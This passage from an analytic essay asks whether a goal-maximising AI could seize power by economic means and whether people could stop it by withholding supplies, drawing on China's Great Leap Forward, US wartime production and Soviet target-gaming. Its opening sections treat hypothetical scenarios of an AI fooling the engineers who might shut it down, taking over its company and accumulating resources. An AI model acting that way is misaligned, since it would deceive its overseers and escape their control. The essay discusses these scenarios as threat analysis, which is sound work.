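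Hanania argues that extra intelligence is useful only for problems of middling difficulty. It doesn't help with a problem as easy as five times five or as hopeless as persuading Xi Jinping to resign and play American football. He thinks taking over the world is close to hopeless. An AI would need an accurate model of the world to learn world politics by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and it could test that model properly only if it already controlled the world. Societies are also hard to model because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of people. Doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15.

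The AI could instead take one step at a time, first winning over the engineers who might switch it off, then gaining control of its company, and so on. Hanania replies that each step would be harder than the last, and that an AI able to fool a few engineers could not necessarily take over a state. The longer it took, the more time people would have to adapt and to build other AIs to oppose it. He suggests that a rational maximiser would foresee this and might settle for making its company more efficient, as its designers intended.

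A reader answered that Hanania was imagining a clever human schemer, whereas an AI far beyond human intelligence might invent weapons and win by force, without needing to manipulate politicians. That is possible, but somebody or something would have to make the weapons, so the question of who would supply the AI remains.

A better reply is that buying things is much simpler than ruling people. A thousand suppliers form 499,500 pairs, but their customer needs only a thousand contracts and can ignore relations among the suppliers. His argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that tries to govern through persuasion than against one that tries to grow rich. Making each step harder would not be enough to limit the AI either, because a successful step also gives it more resources for the next, as in Gans's model.

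Project Vend gives Hanania's argument a little support as it applies to current AI. In that experiment, people manipulated the AI far more than it manipulated them. But training had made those models eager to please, and they were trying to run a shop, not to gain power. Hanania's point about time is harder to dismiss, because an AI that gained power slowly would give people a chance to stop cooperating, if they realised they should.

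### Refusing in time

People have brought down a government by refusing to work for it. On 13 March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and its supporters and the trade unions called a general strike, which about 12 million people joined. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

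Kapp's opponents had several advantages that people might lack against an AI. They noticed the coup immediately, because soldiers had marched into the capital. They already had unions and parties that could organise a strike, and Kapp had nobody to replace the strikers. The American government did have replacements when about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981. It dismissed more than 11,000 of them within days and used supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike to keep about half of flights running at first. The strikers lost, although rebuilding the workforce took years.

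To stop an AI by withholding supplies, people would have to notice the danger and agree to act, and its stocks would have to run out before it could replace the workers it needs. Suppose it will be able to replace the last workers in four years. If people take two years to notice and one to agree, and its stocks last six months, they succeed with six months to spare. If automation takes only three years, they fail. People would probably be slow to notice the danger if the AI paid its bills and made something harmless, whereas in Thompson's case of withheld production they know that the AI will rob them.

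Suppliers would find it hard to agree to refuse an AI's orders, even if many people were alarmed. A supplier that refuses an order loses the whole sale, while everyone shares the benefit of a weaker AI. Suppose 20 firms could each make all the AI needs of some part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If only one firm makes the part, the chance is 90 per cent. Refusal is therefore most likely to work for products like ASML's printing machines, which no other firm makes, and least likely for steel, electricity or ordinary labour.

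A law forbidding all 20 firms to sell to the AI would remove most of this problem, because no firm would lose business to a less scrupulous rival. But a government would have to act while the danger was still uncertain, and until then the suppliers, their employees and the tax office would all be getting money from the AI.

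## What happened when economies were bent to one target

Governments have sometimes pushed a whole economy towards one kind of output, using powers over workers and suppliers that no customer has. China did this with steel in 1958, and the United States did it with weapons from 1942. In both countries the planners knew far less about production than the people they directed, so the two cases give a rough idea of what might happen if an AI with a narrow target took charge of industries it did not fully understand.

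### China's steel drive

On 1 January 1958 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on China to catch up with Britain in 15 years and with the United States in 20 to 30. This began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign whose leaders judged progress largely by steel. By late summer they wanted 10.7 million tons for the year, twice the output of 1957.

The policy of building small steelworks had sensible origins. *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (Wagner, 2011) describes how China needed steel to build railways, but large modern steelworks needed railways to supply them. Small works could serve local needs in the meantime, and in 1957 engineers recommended modest-sized blast furnaces for places with poor transport. But that year the Party turned against its experts, and it demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who warned of trouble. In April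 1958 the government called for 13,000 small steelworks, and by mid-September it claimed there were 350,000.

That month Mao Zedong visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province. He took its furnace for a simple design that anyone could build and run, and he called on the whole population to make steel. But Wagner explains that running such a furnace well took a feeling for sounds, smells and colours that people acquired only through a long apprenticeship. The people with this tacit knowledge lived in the poorest and most isolated districts, where ironmaking had never stopped.

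About 100 million people, or 40 per cent of China's labour force, joined the steel campaign, according to MacroPolo (2018), a research group that studied China's economy. Fewer than four million had worked in the steel industry before. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) describes mud and brick furnaces that burned wood and coal and used scrap metal as raw material. In the best-known accounts, the scrap included families' cooking pots and tools. Melting usable pots into poor-quality iron made people poorer, but the official figures included the iron as new output.

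The Shanghai news site SHINE reports that only eight million tons of the year's steel, or 75 per cent, was usable. Figures that Premier Zhou Enlai gave in August 1959 suggest a similar proportion for pig iron, the crude iron used to make steel. He counted 13.7 million tons, about four million of it from small furnaces, and left out another four to five million tons that was good enough only for simple farm tools. About a quarter of all the pig iron was therefore unsuitable for steelmaking, or about half of the small furnaces' output if all the bad iron came from them. Wagner adds that some iron lay rusting for years probably because nobody could transport it, not because it was bad.

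Results depended heavily on where the furnace was. A survey of 104 small ironworks in December 1958 found that a ton of pig iron cost 108 yuan to make at one works in Shanxi and 852 at one in Liaoning. In Macheng county, where people knew the traditional furnaces well, one commune made 700 tons of pig iron and 100 tons of steel. A propaganda magazine reported this as a triumph, and Wagner thinks it probably was a success. A planner who knew which districts had people skilled in ironmaking could have made more good iron with far fewer people.

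### From steel to famine

Mao's call came at the end of September, when farmers had to bring in the autumn harvest. An and colleagues found that the farm workforce fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958, as people left for factories, building sites and furnaces. A former official in Henan remembered "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest", and some grain rotted in the fields.

The Chinese government did not realise how little grain it had. Local officials competed to report miraculous yields, and the government put the 1958 harvest at 375 million tons, compared with 195 million the year before. It later cut the figure to 250 million and eventually to 200 million. In Guangshan county, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tons when the real one was 88,392, and set the grain levy at 75,500 tons, which was less than a third of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the real one.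 When they could collect only 62,500 tons, they began a brutal campaign to find the grain they thought peasants were hiding.

An and colleagues explain the disaster with a model whose planner closely resembles a narrow optimiser, because it cares only about industrial output. If a share *L* of the workforce farms, industry produces 1 − *L*. The planner maximises

(1 − *L*₀) + β(1 − *L*₁) + β²(1 − *L*₂) + …

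where the subscripts count years and β measures its patience, as δ did for Thompson's AI. Farmers' meals do not appear in this sum. They matter to the planner only because a farmer who eats too little is weaker the next year and grows less grain, and industry needs grain.

A planner that knew how productive its farms were would leave farmers enough to keep working. But in the model, the planner believes that merging small farms into collectives has raised productivity by 40 per cent, when the mergers have lowered it by 5 per cent. Suppose a farmer used to grow 100 units of grain and the planner took 25. The planner now expects 140, so it takes 65 and thinks it is leaving the usual 75. The farmer grows 95 and keeps 30. Farmers are then too weak to work properly, so the next harvest is worse still, even if the planner has discovered its mistake and sent workers back to the land.

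The real figures followed a similar course. The state took 46 million tons of grain in 1957, about 24 per cent of the harvest. In 1959 grain output fell by 15 per cent, but the state took 64 million tons, about 38 per cent of the harvest, and its net grain exports were nearly double their earlier average. Output fell by another 16 per cent in 1960. By then the food available had dropped from more than 2,100 calories per person a day to about 1,500.

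An and colleagues used provincial records to estimate what had caused the collapse in grain output:

| Cause | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The state took too much grain | 51.7% |
| Labour and other resources left grain farming | 28.6% |
| Communal kitchens wasted food | 17.5% |
| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| Farms used more machinery and fertiliser | −15.8% |

The last line is negative because machinery and fertiliser partly offset the losses. These shares are uncertain. The first two add up to about 80 per cent, but a later version of the study, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, puts their total at 61 per cent. The steel drive accounts for only part of the second line, since people also left farming for other industries and construction.

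Estimates of the death toll also differ widely. An and colleagues cite demographers' figures of 18.5 million to 30 million, while Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward* gives 15 million to 55 million. Wagner treats the famine as separate from the steel campaign, whose mass phase lasted only a few months. That is reasonable for judging what the backyard furnaces did by themselves, but they were part of the same rush to industrialise, for which the government took labour and grain from the countryside.

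A shortage of food may not have been the main problem in China's Great Famine. Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, calculate that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. They also find that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates. They argue that this happened because the government could not easily collect new information or respond to it.

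An invented example shows how this could happen. Two regions each need 50 units of grain. The first normally grows 100 and the second 60, so the planner fixes their quotas at 50 and 10. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The first region grows 80, hands over 50 and keeps 30, while the second grows 48, hands over 10 and keeps 38. Both go hungry, and the region that grew more suffers more, although together they grew 128 units and need only 100.

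### American war production

The United States redirected an even larger part of its economy without a famine. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) uses estimates that put national security at 2.2 per cent of output in 1940, 29.8 per cent in 1942 and 44.7 per cent in 1944. A column on the economics site VoxEU uses a different measure, which rises from 1.4 per cent in 1940 to over 37 per cent in 1945.

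The government ordered firms to stop making certain goods. According to Gropman, in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the last civilian car of the war left the factory on 10 February 1942. Car makers went on to produce more than half the country's aircraft engines and 80 per cent of its tanks and tank parts.

The system for allocating materials worked badly at first. Officials ranked contracts by urgency, and factories had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. Nobody wanted the blame for a delay, so officials and contractors marked almost everything A-1. When the government added higher ranks, contracts moved up into those too. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war effort, records that scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped briefly in the summer and autumn of 1942 because they had run out of materials.

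The armed services had also ordered far more than industry could make. In January 1942 their programmes for the year came to $60 billion, but the War Production Board, the agency in charge, thought only about $40 billion was feasible. Industry beat that estimate by 10 per cent but still fell about $16 billion short of the orders. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort ships. Firms built factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials. Almost everyone wanted to win the war, but each supply officer saw mainly his own programme. Copies of an AI could make the same mistake, even if they shared a goal, if each saw only its own factory.

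The Board next tried to set the materials for each plant itself, using detailed reports from about 10,000 large contractors. It soon replaced this with the Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943 and rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The Board divided these metals among the army, the navy and other agencies. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed some on to their own suppliers, so the Board did not need to know how much copper each small firm needed. Each order carried a numbered allotment, which the mill that made the metal had to honour.

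Some agencies probably still asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, when the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted about 85 per cent of what they had requested, and they did not pass all of that on to contractors.

Many historians have credited the Plan with the large rise in weapons production between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that production had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the Plan became compulsory. They also found no clear statistical evidence that the Plan made output grow faster. They compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush, because high prices and wages drew firms and workers into war production without anyone telling each of them what to do.

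This is good evidence that the Plan did not cause the boom. It is weaker evidence against government control in general. Although the government left much of the work of reaching the target to the market, it chose the target, bought the output, paid for many of the factories and had banned the production of hundreds of competing goods.

Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, wrote that his job was to show industry what the country needed, not to tell it how to do its work. International Silver, which had made tableware, switched to surgical instruments, automatic rifles and cartridge belts, and at its peak produced three million petrol bombs a month. Officials in Washington could not have planned that switch from a list of the firm's machines. Industry still lost efficiency in switching to war production. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were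 only about 75 per cent as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939.

American civilians gave up new cars and put up with rationing of petrol, shoes and meat, but they did not starve, so a planner's ignorance does not always lead to disaster. The United States was much richer than China and began with unemployed workers and idle factories to draw on. An office also represented civilians' claims on materials, and civilians could vote the government out.

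### Soviet targets and the giant nail

In a famous story, a Soviet nail factory receives a target for the number of nails and makes only tiny ones. When the planners change the target to weight, it makes only huge ones. There is little evidence that this factory existed. A cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, probably from 1954, shows a factory that has met its whole target with one gigantic nail. A later report in the American magazine *Newsweek*, from 1957, may be true. It presented the story of the small and large nails as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev.

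Less comical cases are better documented. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its target was in tons. Transport firms with targets in tonne-kilometres had a reason to carry heavy goods over long distances. The John Locke Foundation, an American free-market think tank, quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on sheet steel, which came out too heavy when the target was in tons and too thin when it was in square metres. The economist Alec Nove also described Soviet sheet steel as notoriously heavy and thick.

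In these cases the factory met its target, but the ministry did not get what it wanted. A paperclip maximiser is more like the factory manager than the ministry, because it has no goal beyond the target. If tiny paperclips counted, it would make tiny paperclips and consider its goal fully met. It would have the ministry's problem only if it set targets for subordinates that cared about the targets and not about paperclips. The AI Salib describes, which comes to value bending metal for its own sake, would be such a subordinate.

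### Failing at the target and doing harm anyway

Chinese planners' ignorance of local conditions lowered output of steel, the very product they wanted. They wasted about a quarter of the steel in 1958, and some of that waste had once been usable metal. According to An and colleagues, official steel output more than tripled between 1957 and 1960, then fell abruptly in 1961 to near its old level. The state's modern plants still made most of the good iron in 1958 because their staff knew how to run them. This evidence supports Hayek's claim, that planners waste resources they do not understand, more than Mises's claim that they cannot plan at all.

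The waste in China did nothing to protect people, because the government took the workers and the grain at the start and found out only later how little it had gained. In Guangshan, officials responded to the shortfall by searching harder for grain rather than taking less. An AI that misjudges production can therefore fail at its own target and still cause a catastrophe, and it may take even more from people to make up for the failure.

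In the model, the planner's ignorance also made it treat farmers worse than its goal required. A better-informed planner would have left them more to eat, but only while it needed their work. Once it no longer needed them, better information would only help it find what they had.

The comparison with China has limits, even for an AI that still needed people. Much of the misinformation there came from officials who exaggerated to please their superiors or protect themselves. American officials misled their superiors too. An office that allocated aluminium for aircraft kept what one account called a "double set of books". An AI that used its own sensors and copies would avoid some of this, but not the errors that come from measuring the wrong things. Chinese peasants also resisted, which machines would not do. Many got rid of their draught animals when they feared that the communes would take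 them without fair payment, and the national stock fell by 10 million between 1956 and 1958.

The planners' dependence on people also helped end the disaster. Hungry farmers grew less grain, and without grain the government could not feed its industrial workers. From 1960 the government took less grain from the countryside and sent tens of millions of people back to farming, and from 1961 it imported grain. An AI that depended on human miners and engineers might change course for the same reason, but China's government did so only after millions had died.
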